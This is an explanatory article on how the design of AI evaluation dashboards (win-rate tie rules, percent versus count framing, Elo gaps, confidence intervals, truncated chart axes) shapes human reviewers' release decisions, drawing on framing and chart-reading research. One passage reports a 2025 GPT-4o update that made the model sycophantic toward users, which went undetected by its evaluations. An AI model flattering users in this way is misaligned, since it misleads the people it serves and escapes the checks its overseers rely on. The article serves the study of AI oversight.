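# How evaluation dashboards and metric displays shape human judgments of AI behavior

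## What overseers of AI see and what they decide

An evaluation dashboard is a screen or report that gathers the results of tests on an AI model, such as how often people preferred its answers to another model's, how often it produced something harmful, and how close it came to a limit the developer set in advance. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test new versions on hundreds or thousands of prompts at a time. Nobody reads every reply, so people rely on summaries. Somebody has to decide whether a summary shows a percentage or a count, whether it describes replies as "safe" or "harmful", and whether it compares the model with last month's version or with a rival's model.

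Researchers study whether the design of an evaluation display changes what people conclude from identical results. A display here means everything about how results are presented, including wording, numbers, charts, colors, order, and what the designer left out. An overseer is anyone whose judgment of an AI system affects its training, testing or release. Experimenters have studied how the public, managers and doctors read figures, and to a lesser extent how people rate AI outputs. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varied the display shown to the people who review a model for release. Much of the argument therefore relies on analogy, and the strength of the analogy depends on who these reviewers are and what they have to decide.

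### Raters, red-teamers and release reviewers

A rater scores or compares individual outputs. Each decision is small, but developers train models on many of them or average them into the figures that other people read. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a fairly typical screen. The rater sees one prompt and two completions, scores each completion from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), and can label common failures. The rater then picks one of five verdicts, from "much better" for one completion to "much better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. Software shuffles the order of the completions because raters may favor a position. A full evaluation covers 800 samples and uses about 65 annotators on average.

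Some screens show raters more than the answers they are judging. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters also see reference notes and an analysis of what the user wanted, which are meant to ground their judgments in facts instead of intuition. But the model being trained wrote the analysis, so raters see its account of the task alongside the answers. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) instead withheld information. Its raters compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform without seeing vote counts, dates or author names, any of which could have hinted at how the platform's users had received an answer. What to show raters is unsettled even for simple fact-checking, where *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that some kinds of AI help made people follow the AI too readily.

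A red-teamer tries to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, and decides where to attack next, when to stop and how serious a finding is. Red-teamers work mainly from the model's own replies, so a summary display is less likely to influence their decisions. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had months of access to snapshots of GPT-4o at different stages of training before its launch in 2024. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a red team should get extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort.

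Red-teaming results often reach overseers as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of targets that give way after a stated number of attempts. These two figures can differ greatly. If a safeguard fails on 0.8% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times gets through at least once about 55% of the time.

A release reviewer reads evaluation results and recommends whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the material for ChatGPT updates in spring 2025 included scores on fixed test sets, safety evaluations that could block a launch, the impressions of in-house experts who had spent time with the model, and small trials with real users, summarized as thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences.

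Severe risks get more formal treatment. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile automated test results into a Capabilities Report. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. An internal committee of leaders reads the report and either judges whether the model has reached that level or asks for deeper study. Company leadership then makes the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment during external deployment. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues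 criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment.

So a release reviewer can be several summaries removed from anything the model wrote. But reviewers have more to go on than a dashboard, and they can ask questions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists expert consultation, outside research and monitoring after release among the sources for a risk assessment. According to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and had many other times asked for information or more data before final review. Unlike a participant in a typical display experiment, who sees one screen and cannot request the raw data, a reviewer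 can ask for it, but only if something on the display looks suspicious enough to prompt the request.

### From an output to a recommendation

Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) built a tool at Google for developers deciding whether an updated model is good enough to replace the old one. *LLM Comparator* describes the steps from a model's output to a chart. In this case another language model rated the outputs, but human ratings go through much the same steps.

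The developer first chooses a baseline to compare with the candidate (the model under review). The baseline is usually the incumbent (the model the candidate would replace) or another model with a good record. Every later judgment of "better" or "worse" is relative to this baseline, so a candidate that beats a weak incumbent may still be worse than a competing model.

The AI judge at Google gave each verdict as a phrase with a short rationale, and software turned the phrase into a score, from 1.5 for "A is much better" and 1.0 for "A is better" down to −1.5 when B was much better. Because the judge's verdicts varied from run to run, developers often repeated the comparison and averaged the scores. An average above 0.3 counted as a win for A, below −0.3 as a win for B, and anything between as a tie. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 would turn some wins into ties without any change in the models'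 responses.

Evaluation designers also choose the order of the questions that human raters answer. Cohere's raters score each answer before comparing the two. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, raters first give an overall preference, which the software locks before showing the detailed questions. The stated purpose is to stop raters from rationalizing after the fact.

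The verdicts are then combined into a win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output. Without ties this is simple counting, but ties can be handled in several ways. If a model has 390 wins, 310 losses and 300 ties, its win rate is 54% under the rule in *Command A*, which counts a tie as half a win. Leaving out the ties gives 55.7%, and counting only outright wins gives 39%. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), where law students and researchers judged simulated questions from judges, a model gets the point if one annotator prefers it and another calls a tie. *Too Good to Be Real?* decides each item by a majority of 100 annotators, so a 51 to 49 vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

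A chart's scale and colors can also affect how people read a result. When 54% and 46% are drawn as bars, the first bar is 17% taller than the second if the axis starts at zero, but more than twice as tall if it starts at 40%. In Google's tool, blue marked rows where the judge preferred model A, red marked rows where it preferred model B, and gray marked ties. Someone used to seeing red as a warning could mistake the red rows for failures, when red meant only that model B had won.

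Kahng and colleagues also watched six Google employees use the tool on their own recent evaluations. One saw that the overall score favored the baseline and went straight to the examples where the new model had scored worst. Another hid the score column and tried to predict the scores from the answers alone. A study of six people with no comparison group can't establish an effect, but the first case suggests that a summary may influence overseers before they reach a verdict, by directing which outputs they read. Developers also wanted to know why a model had received, say, a 56% win rate, which the number alone didn't explain.

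The person who writes the final recommendation chooses which results to put first, whether to mention the uncertainty, and which tests to leave out.

### One result in several forms

An invented case shows how much the forms of display can differ. A candidate model wins 540 of 1,000 comparisons with the incumbent, with no ties. In a separate safety test, the candidate gives 16 harmful responses to 2,000 prompts, and the incumbent gives 10 in 2,000. The company's release limit is a harmful response rate of 1%.

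| Result | Form | Figure on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Win rate | 54% |
| Preference | Net margin, wins minus losses | +8 points |
| Preference | Elo gap | about +28 |
| Preference | 95% confidence interval for the win rate | about 50.9% to 57.1% |
| Harm | Harmful-response rate | 0.8% |
| Harm | Safe-response rate | 99.2% |
| Harm | Absolute change | 0.3 points worse |
| Harm | Relative change | 60% worse |
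| Harm | Distance from the limit | 0.2 points under |
| Harm | 95% confidence interval for the change | about −0.2 to +0.8 points |

Elo ratings come from chess, where the gap between two players' ratings represents the odds that one beats the other. A 54% win rate corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(0.54/0.46), or about 28 points, while odds of ten to one correspond to a gap of 400. Leaderboards use this kind of scale because it can rank many models even if some pairs have been compared more often than others. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* calculates its ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system a strength such that the ratio of two strengths gives the odds between them. The scale has no natural zero, so percentage differences between ratings are meaningless. A candidate at 1,528 looks about 2% better than an incumbent at 1,500, but adding 1,000 to both ratings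 would shrink that percentage without changing the odds.

A delta is the difference between a model's score and a comparison score, usually the incumbent's. The rate of harmful responses rose from 0.5% to 0.8%, an absolute increase of 0.3 percentage points and a relative increase of 60%. Measured as safe responses, the same change is a fall from 99.5% to 99.2%, a relative decrease of only 0.3%. The candidate gave 16 harmful responses out of 2,000, four below the 1% limit of 20.

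Four responses is not much, so the confidence intervals matter. A confidence interval is a range that expresses uncertainty about an average or a rate estimated from a sample. If the company drew many fresh samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The interval for the win rate stays above 50%, so the candidate's lead is probably real, though it could be tiny. The interval for the change in harm includes zero. The data are consistent with a candidate that is slightly safer than the incumbent, or one with well over twice its harmful rate. The label "no significant difference" would be correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean "no difference". The interval for the candidate's own harmful rate is roughly 0.5% to 1.3% by the usual Wilson method, and the limit falls inside it.

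Forecasting a single new result requires a prediction interval, which is usually much wider than these ranges. For example, a customer who ran 20 comparisons of the same kind should expect the candidate to win about 6 to 15 of them.

The interval for the change in harm is also calculated as if the two sets of responses were independent. If both models answered the same 2,000 prompts, an analyst can pair the answers, and the conclusion may change. Suppose the candidate gave harmful responses to the same 10 prompts as the incumbent, plus six more. The paired interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points and no longer includes zero, though the two percentages on the dashboard are unchanged.

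Published intervals may also be too narrow. Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations, which analysts use to build intervals, are 40 to 60% too small, according to the summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If the standard error for the invented win rate were too small by that much, the corrected interval would extend below 50% and the lead would be in doubt. Many displays have no intervals, so a ranked list doesn't show which gaps between models are statistically significant. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

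### Measuring, reading and judging

A bad verdict on a model can have three quite different causes, and a better display can fix only some of them.

The metric may measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and it later wrote that none of its deployment evaluations had tracked sycophancy. Displaying the existing scores differently would not have supplied that measurement. Research on displays mostly does not examine whether the metric is valid, which is a large subject of its own.

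An overseer may also misread a sound metric. They might take 28 Elo points for a 28% improvement, or think that 95% of future win rates will fall between 50.9% and 57.1%. An experimenter can score these mistakes against a right answer.

The way a metric is presented can shift an overseer's judgment even when the overseer reads every figure correctly. A reviewer can know that 0.8% of responses were harmful and still feel easier about a model introduced as 99.2% safe. Experimenters have no correct answer against which to score a decision to release a model, so they usually show the same figures in different forms to different groups and compare the groups' judgments.

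When reviewers make different recommendations after seeing a result in two forms, the interpretation depends on whether both forms carried the same information. "0.8% harmful" and "99.2% safe" are equivalent, so if recommendations differ between them, something other than the evidence made the difference. "60% worse" and "0.3 points worse" carry different information. A 60% increase could take the harmful rate from 0.5% to 0.8% or from 10% to 16%, and a reviewer who sees only the relative figure has some reason to be more alarmed. A confidence interval also adds information that an average alone lacks, so if reviewers change their recommendations after seeing one, the new recommendations may well be better.

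## Theories of why the same result can be judged differently

Psychologists have several explanations for why a reviewer might be more comfortable with "99.2% safe" than with "0.8% harmful". They tested most of these ideas on students and shoppers, long before evaluation dashboards existed. They disagree about the mechanism, and therefore about which displays are likely to skew reviewers' judgments.

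### Gains, losses and the reference point

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, a value they treat as neutral. Someone who expected a $1,000 bonus may therefore experience $800 as a loss. Economists had usually assumed that people judge an outcome by the total wealth it leaves them with.

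Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the idea. Their value function converts a gain or loss x into a subjective value v:

- for gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- for losses, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

The exponent is below 1, so each additional unit counts slightly less than the one before, and doubling a gain multiplies its value by only about 1.84. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size.

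The invented candidate from the earlier example gave harmful responses to 0.8% of prompts, compared with 0.5% for the incumbent and a release limit of 1%. Measured from the limit, this result is a gain of 0.2 percentage points, which has a value of about +0.24 under the function. Measured from the incumbent, it is a loss of 0.3 points, with a value of about −0.78. The same safety result therefore looks like a small gain on a display that compares it with the limit, and like a loss with more than three times the impact on one that compares it with the incumbent. The choice of units is arbitrary, and counting harmful responses per 2,000 prompts instead of using percentage points would change the values to about +3.4 and −10.9 but leave their ratio the same.

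Prospect theory's parameters come from money gambles. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory to choose between gambles and sure amounts. In other questions, the typical student would accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning a larger sum only if the win was at least $202. Nobody has shown that release reviewers react to a rise in harmful responses as the students did to a possible $100 loss, so the prediction that losses weigh more than equal gains probably applies to reviewers better than the specific loss-aversion estimate of 2.25 does.

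Prospect theory also can't predict which reference point a reviewer will use when a dashboard shows both the limit and the incumbent's score. The theory divides a choice into two phases. People first form a picture of the options, including a reference point, and then value what they have pictured. The theory's formulas cover only the second phase. For the first, Tversky and Kahneman write, "no formal theory of framing is available". A designer can print the delta in large type and the limit in a footnote, but only an experiment could show whether reviewers then measure from the incumbent's score.

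The second part of prospect theory concerns probabilities. People tend to choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Tversky and Kahneman describe the pattern with a weighting function, w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 17%, and a 90% chance gets about 77%.

It's tempting to conclude that reviewers will overweight a harmful-response rate of 0.8%. But the formula fits the data well only between 5% and 95%. Below that, according to Tversky and Kahneman, people may greatly overweight a probability or ignore it altogether, so for rare harms the theory doesn't even settle the direction of the error. (Experimenters have since estimated weights of this kind for statements about an AI system's accuracy.)

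High stakes don't seem to remove the distortion. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at roughly three times its average payoff. Professional experience may not remove the distortion either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers about bets on the stock market, and 53% chose a combination that the standard theory of rational choice rules out. Both findings are about how people treat probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about reference points.

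### Three kinds of framing

Framing means describing the same facts in different terms. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) argued that studies of framing had produced mixed results because researchers used the word "framing" for three different manipulations.

In risky choice framing, describing the same options as gains or as losses changes people's willingness to take a risk. Suppose a company expects a new model to give 600 harmful replies a day and has two possible fixes. Fix A will certainly prevent 200 of them. Fix B has a one-in-three chance of preventing all 600 and otherwise prevents none. Described this way, both fixes look like gains. By Tversky and Kahneman's formulas, B is worth about 88% as much as A, so people should prefer A. The same outcomes can also be described as losses, with A certain to leave 400 harmful replies and B having a two-in-three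 chance of leaving all 600. The formulas then make B about a fifth less bad than A, so people should switch to B.

Attribute framing affects how people evaluate a single characteristic of a single thing, with no gamble involved. "0.8% harmful" and "99.2% safe" are attribute frames for the same result. The usual example is Levin and Gaeth's 1988 study, *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, in which consumers who saw ground beef labeled "75% lean" rated it better than those who saw it labeled "25% fat". A common explanation, which doesn't rely on loss aversion, is that "lean" brings more pleasant things to mind.

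Levin and Gaeth also found that the difference shrank when the consumers tasted the meat. They suggest that people average the label with everything else they know, so direct experience weakens its effect. If that holds for AI, raters and red-teamers should be fairly resistant to a label such as "99.2% safe", because they read the model's replies themselves. A release reviewer who has seen only the summary has no such experience to weigh against the label. This is an inference from a study of hamburger meat, but it is easy to test.

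Goal framing affects how persuasive a message is. The message can stress what the company gains by acting ("another week of red-teaming could catch serious failures") or what it loses by not acting ("without another week of red-teaming we could miss serious failures"). This kind of framing matters more for the memo that accompanies a recommendation than for the dashboard.

### Anchors and small samples

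Anchoring concerns estimates of numbers, unlike framing, which mostly concerns how good or bad something seems. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) lists adjustment from an anchor among the shortcuts people use to predict a quantity. People start from a value that is already available and adjust it to fit the question. *Heuristics*, a web chapter on behavioral economics, explains that people often start from weak or irrelevant anchors and then adjust too little.

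In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 45% among people who saw 65 and 25% among those who saw 10, according to Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment*.

Unlike the wheel, which was obviously irrelevant, the numbers on a dashboard usually bear on the question. A reviewer who has to guess how often a model will misbehave in public should start from its 0.8% rate in testing. But the reviewer's guess may stay too close to 0.8% when real users ask very different things from the test prompts. A label could have the same effect as a number, and experimenters have tested this on people who rate AI outputs.

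The 1974 paper also describes an error that could affect anyone reading a win rate. Tversky and Kahneman imagine an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one color and one third are another. One person draws five balls and gets four red and one white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and eight white. Most people think the first person has much better evidence that the urn is mostly red, because 80% is more impressive than 60%. But the odds that it is mostly red are 8 to 1 after the first sample and 16 to 1 after the second. Each red ball doubles the odds and each white ball halves them, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many more red balls than white were drawn, which is three in the first sample and four in the second.

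If the balls were comparisons between two models, the first sample would be an 80% win rate from five comparisons. Readers need to see the number of comparisons alongside the percentage, but showing it may not be enough, since people in these experiments knew the sample sizes and largely ignored them. Experienced research psychologists made related mistakes about small samples in their own field.

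### One model at a time or two side by side

Many evaluation metrics are hard to interpret because the reader doesn't know what a good value looks like. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed that this ignorance can reverse people's preferences.

Hsee asked 116 students what they would pay for a secondhand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but a torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect, so the cover had more influence on offers until students could compare the number of entries. The difference between the two groups that saw only one dictionary was weak on its own, though the reversal as a whole was highly significant.

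Another of Hsee's experiments is closer to a safety dashboard. It described two CD players by how many discs they held and by their "total harmonic distortion", a percentage for which lower is better. One player held five discs and had 0.003% distortion, while the other held 20 and had 0.01%. Students who saw both players offered more for the one with less distortion, while students who saw one at a time offered more for the one that held more discs. Hsee then told other groups that most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These groups offered more for the player with less distortion, whether they saw the players together or one at a time.

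A harmful-response rate is similarly hard to judge on its own. A reviewer who sees only "0.8%" may not know whether comparable models score 0.1% or 5%, and may give more weight to something easier to judge, such as a green "passed" badge or an impressive sample answer. Showing the current model's score or the range among recent models would give the reviewer a basis for comparison. Release reviewers know far more about their metrics than the students in Hsee's study knew about distortion, so the effect should be smallest for metrics a company has used for years and largest for new tests.

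When people evaluate options separately, leaving something out can also make an option look better. In a later study, Hsee (1998) found that people who judged one set of dinnerware at a time preferred 24 intact pieces to a set with 31 intact pieces, including the same 24, plus a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. By analogy, a report that lists 24 passed tests could look better than one that lists those 24, seven more passes and a few failures. A reviewer who sees only the shorter report has no reason to suspect that other results were left out. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies in which preferences changed systematically between joint and separate evaluation, so the pattern extends beyond dictionaries and dinnerware.

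### Information in the choice of words

Psychologists have commonly treated framing effects as evidence of irrationality, because a sensible person should respond the same way to two logically equivalent descriptions. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logical equivalence isn't enough to justify this expectation, because people choose their words for reasons and a listener can learn something from the choice. They call two frames "information equivalent" only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

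Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast the explanation based on pleasant associations with one based on inference. A shopper may take "75% lean" on ground beef to imply that beef is typically less lean, and "25% fat" to imply that it is typically less fatty. If sellers do choose labels this way, the shopper is right to use the hint.

The same reasoning applies to a person writing up a model's results. Suppose analysts report results as a "harmful" rate for 60% of the models that worry them and 20% of the models that don't. A reviewer who thinks the two kinds of model are equally common and reads "0.8% harmful" should conclude there is a 75% chance that this model worries the analyst. Under these assumptions, a more cautious recommendation is reasonable even though the wording doesn't change the rate.

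This objection is serious, but it applies less to an automated dashboard than to a memo. If software uses the word "harmful" to report every model's result, the word gives no information about this particular model. The designer had some reason for choosing the template, but probably chose it before the model existed. A reviewer who still reacts to the word is either drawing an unsupported inference or responding to the word's unpleasantness.

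Few people dispute that framing effects exist, and Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) call them highly robust. The disagreement is about how to interpret them. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue that laboratory results count as errors only under conditions that often don't hold. They also report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and that hearing arguments on both sides barely changes their minds. Whether or not these responses are errors, a company that wants two reviewers to reach the same verdict on the same model has a practical reason to care about framing. And even if a frame carries some information, people may respond to it too strongly or too weakly.

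### Lost information and misused information

To determine the right amount, a researcher needs a standard for how well someone could have done with a given display. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides one for decisions made with AI advice. It adapts a method that Yifan Wu, Jessica Hullman and others had developed for studies of information displays such as charts.

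The researcher first defines the decision formally by specifying the unknown fact, the probability of each possible value, what the person sees, what the person can do, and how many points each action earns given the truth. The researcher then computes two expected scores for an ideal reader who uses probabilities perfectly. The rational baseline is the score without the display, and the rational benchmark is the score with it. The difference between them is the most the display could be worth to anyone.

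A hypothetical example shows how this separates two kinds of failure. Half of a company's candidates are acceptable, and a reviewer earns a point for each correct verdict. An ideal reviewer is right 50% of the time without a display, 80% with only a pass or fail badge, and 90% with a detailed display. Real reviewers are right 70% of the time with either display.

| Display | Ideal reader | Real reviewers | Lost because the display omits information | Lost because reviewers misuse what they see |
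|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed results | 90% | 70% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Badge only | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 10 points |

The company could improve the badge by adding results, but adding results to the detailed display wouldn't help until reviewers made better use of those already there. Researchers who recorded only the 70% would miss this difference and conclude that the display had no effect.

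The benchmark also accounts for Sher and McKenzie's objection. If analysts' wording depends on how worried they are, the wording gives the reader information, and the ideal reader's score rises. If a template fixes the wording, "0.8% harmful" and "99.2% safe" have identical benchmarks, and any gap in the quality of reviewers' decisions comes from misusing the information.

Guo and colleagues divide misuse further for cases where a person must choose between an AI's verdict and their own. Suppose a rater and an AI judge disagree on 100 comparisons, with the AI right on 60 and the rater right on 40. An ideal reader could use the clues on the screen to tell who is right each time and would score 100 points, the benchmark. Always following the AI scores 60, the baseline. The real rater follows the AI 80 times and scores 68.

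Following the AI 80 times could have earned at most 80 points, because at least 20 of those verdicts were wrong. The 20 points between 100 and 80 are the "reliance loss", from following the AI too often, and the 12 points between 80 and 68 are the "discrimination loss", from following it on the wrong occasions. A warning that the AI makes mistakes might reduce the first loss without changing the second. Guo and colleagues prefer this breakdown to counting how often people accept wrong advice, since even an ideal reader will sometimes accept it.

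Applying the method to a release decision is harder, because someone has to decide how bad each mistake would be. For the candidate with 16 harmful responses in 2,000, a reader who began with no opinion about the true rate should put the chance that it exceeds the 1% limit at about 22%. The ideal reader then releases the model if a wrongful release is as bad as a wrongful delay, but holds it back if a wrongful release is more than about 3.5 times as bad. Two reviewers could read the display perfectly and still make different decisions because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

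### What the theories predict for dashboards

Most of the theories imply that a comparison figure will change judgments, but they differ on how.

| Theory | Delta from the incumbent | Threshold line | Score on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | A decline weighs more than an equal improvement | Crossing the line matters more than an equal change on one side of it | No prediction until the reader adopts a reference point |
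| Attribute framing | Positive or negative wording shifts the verdict | "Within the limit" sounds better than "close to the limit" | "99.2% safe" looks better than "0.8% harmful" |
| Anchoring | Estimates move toward the incumbent's score | Estimates move toward the limit | Forecasts stay too close to the score |
| Evaluability | An unfamiliar metric gains influence | The line gives the metric a scale | An unfamiliar metric has little influence |
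| Information leakage | Readers ask why the author chose this comparison | Readers ask why the author drew attention to the limit | Readers treat the author's wording as a hint |

Deltas offer a fairly clean way to test prospect theory against evaluability. An experimenter could show some reviewers a candidate that is 0.3 points safer than the incumbent and show other reviewers a candidate that is 0.3 points less safe. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts that the second delta will have 2.25 times the effect of the first, while evaluability alone gives no reason to expect a stronger effect.

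With a limit of 1%, the same parameters imply that a rise in the harmful rate from 0.9% to 1.1% feels about twice as bad as a rise from 0.7% to 0.9%. If the company raised the limit to 5%, prospect theory predicts that a rate of 0.8% would look much more comfortable, because it would be 4.2 percentage points below the limit instead of 0.2. Anchoring predicts that a reviewer who sees 5% first will give a higher estimate of how often the model will do harm after release than one who sees 1% first. The same reviewer could show both effects, expecting more harm but worrying less about it, so an experiment has to measure the estimate and the verdict separately.

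An experiment could test why readers judge "99.2% safe" more favorably than "0.8% unsafe" by comparing readers who believe a colleague chose the wording with readers who know that software chose it at random. If readers favor "99.2% safe" because they treat the choice of wording as evidence, as the information leakage account holds, the advantage should disappear in the second group, but it should remain if it comes from pleasant associations.

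## Experiments on reading charts of performance

Framing theories mostly concern words and numbers, but dashboards also use charts. A chart shows each number as a height or a position, so the designer must choose a scale, which affects how large a difference appears. Most participants in experiments on this effect were crowd workers or students looking at invented data. Some were experts, but none was deciding whether to release an AI model.

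### One win rate on two axes

Suppose a designer draws the invented candidate's 54% win rate as a bar on a chart 10 centimeters tall. If the vertical axis runs from 0% to 100%, the bar is 5.4 centimeters tall. A line at 50%, where the two models would be tied, is at 5 centimeters. The top of the bar is 4 millimeters above the line, so the bar is 1.08 times the line's height.

If the axis runs from 50% to 56%, the bar is 6.7 centimeters tall. The 50% line is now the bottom of the chart, so the candidate's lead over an even split is 67 millimeters tall instead of 4, almost 17 times as tall. The bar's height can no longer be meaningfully expressed as a ratio to the height of the 50% line, which is now zero.

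If a second candidate wins 52% of its comparisons, the first candidate's bar is 4% taller than the second's on the full axis and twice as tall on the short axis. The full axis correctly shows that the first candidate won about 4% more comparisons, and the short axis correctly shows that its lead over an even split is twice as large. Another drawback of the short axis is that it cuts off the 95% confidence interval for the 54% win rate, which extends to about 57.1%.

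### What readers conclude from a truncated axis

A truncated axis starts above zero. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart in which one bar is six times as tall as another, although the tax rates they represent differ by about 13%. The numbers on such a chart can all be correct, and the bars can match the axis, unlike the mis-scaled bars OpenAI showed at the launch of GPT-5.

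Correll and colleagues tested how the starting point of a chart's axis affects readers' judgments. They asked 40 people on the research site Prolific to rate, from 1 to 5, how different the two or three values in a chart were, or how quickly they were changing. The axis started at 0%, 25% or 50%. Starting it at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and starting it at 50% raised ratings further.

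Some designers make an exception for line charts, arguing that a line represents values by position and a bar by length. Correll and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

A second experiment tested whether making the truncation obvious helps. In it, 32 people saw ordinary truncated bars, bars with a visible break near the bottom, and bars that faded out at the bottom as if they continued below the chart. The ratings didn't differ significantly between designs (p = 0.05, right at the usual cut-off). A break in the axis clearly didn't remove the effect of truncation, but with so few people the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

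To test whether people were overlooking the axis, a third experiment required 25 participants to type in the values of the first and last bars before giving a rating. Their estimates of the change were no less accurate on truncated charts, but their ratings still rose with truncation. Apparently, people can read both values and work out the difference, yet still feel that it is bigger because it looks bigger.

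Teaching people about truncation doesn't fully protect them either. Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, ran five studies in which 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger on truncated charts. The effect persisted after participants had learned about it, and scores on a test of graph literacy didn't predict its size. PhD students showed the effect too. Those in quantitative fields were slightly less affected than those in the humanities, but only when nobody had warned them about truncated axes. The result for PhD students is probably the most relevant to release reviewers, many of whom have quantitative training.

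A more recent study, *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* (Wijnker, Burger and colleagues, 2026), tested corrections by asking 130 Dutch vocational students and recent graduates to rate the differences shown in charts on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rated the differences 8.4 points higher in misleading charts than in accurate charts of the same data. They then saw corrected versions of the misleading charts, which they rated 10 points lower than the originals. On new charts, they still rated the misleading ones 6 points higher than the accurate ones. These figures combine results for truncated bars, badly scaled pictures and three-dimensional pie charts. Everyone saw corrections, so practice alone could explain some of the improvement.

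Wijnker and colleagues also interviewed ten students as they read the charts. Many noticed that an axis didn't start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. One student who recognized that the charts were misleading said of them, "it influences you a lot".

### Impressions and correct answers

These ratings have no right answer. Nobody can prove that a rise in score from 40% to 50% deserves a 3 instead of a 4. Correll and colleagues make this point and therefore reject a simple division of charts into honest and dishonest ones.

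Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, showed 122 people bar charts of monthly profits in two years and asked them questions that had right answers. Some participants had to say which of two months had the larger gap between the years. They did about equally well whether or not the axis was truncated, which makes sense because truncation stretches every gap by the same factor.

Other participants had to say which month had the larger percentage change, a task in which truncating the axis can reverse the visual order. Suppose a new model raises a coding score from 80 to 92, a 15% improvement, and a translation score from 60 to 66, a 10% improvement. If the axis starts at 55, the coding bars are 25 and 37 units tall, so the second looks 48% taller than the first. The translation bars are 5 and 11 units tall, so the second looks 120% taller. Anyone judging by the bars would think translation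 had improved by the larger percentage. For these scores, the order reverses on any axis that starts above 40.

When truncation reversed the order in this way, participants were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than with a full axis. Truncation that kept the order made little difference. A truncated chart is therefore fairly safe for judging which score rose by more points, but riskier for judging proportions.

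Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, concluded that truncating a chart's axis matters less than many people think. They showed 247 American adults a line chart of the growing population of a fictional bird, with either a full or a truncated axis. Some participants read that the bird was endangered, and others that it was invasive. The story changed their opinion of the trend by 1.86 points on a five-point scale. In a simple analysis, truncating the axis changed it by only 0.25 points and raised estimates of the population's growth by about 9 percentage points. Neither effect of truncation was significant once the researchers added graph literacy to the statistical model.

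But the effects had not necessarily gone away. The larger model lets the effect of the axis vary with literacy, so its main figure for the axis, 5.68 percentage points, seems to describe someone who scored zero on the literacy test. The average score was about 1.74 out of 4, and the model adds 1.96 percentage points to the effect for each point of literacy. For an average participant, the implied effect is 5.68 + 1.96 × 1.74, or about 9.1 percentage points, practically the same as before. The same calculation for opinions gives about 0.26 points, compared with 0.25 in the simple analysis.

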